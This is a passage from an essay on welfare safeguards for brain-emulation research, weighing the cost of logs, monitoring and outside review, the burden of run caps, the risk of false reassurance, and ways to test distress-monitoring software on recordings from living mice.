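Logs, monitoring and an outside reviewer would add little to the cost of an emulation project. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) estimates that emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, so spending a million on these safeguards would add at most 1%. A mouse project would presumably cost far more. The simulated body is a larger expense, mainly because someone has to connect the senses correctly, but developers need a body anyway for behavioural tests.

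Delay could be the greater burden. A team that reached its ten-hour cap would have to stop and apply for more, while a rival without a cap carried on. A laboratory that adopted the protocol alone might fall behind without preventing many bad runs. That is a good reason to make the limits a condition of a licence, as Britain does for animal experiments, but not to skip the precautions that take the least effort. A team that refuses to record whether its emulation has any sensory input is acting much like the two pest exterminators Bostrom imagines, who hear what might be knocking inside a sealed building and start pumping in the gas because they aren't sure.

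A harder objection to answer is that the rules could give false reassurance. A laboratory might follow every rule and conclude that its emulation was comfortable, even though the anaesthetic settings had failed or the virtual nest gave it no comfort. Researchers can measure slow waves, complexity and stress signals in an emulation, but these only show how closely it resembles an animal they already assume has experiences. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), an unreviewed preprint, is therefore too optimistic when it argues that Eon's virtual fly turns digital suffering from a philosophical question into one of measurement.

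The team can test the monitoring software without running an emulation, by feeding it recordings from frightened and anaesthetised living mice and checking whether it signals a stop when it should. Reviewers can check the signals that reach the brain model, since the simulated body may look active even when the brain model receives almost no input. Laboratories could also publish how many runs they stopped and why. If a laboratory never stopped any, its reviewers should first check whether the monitor works.
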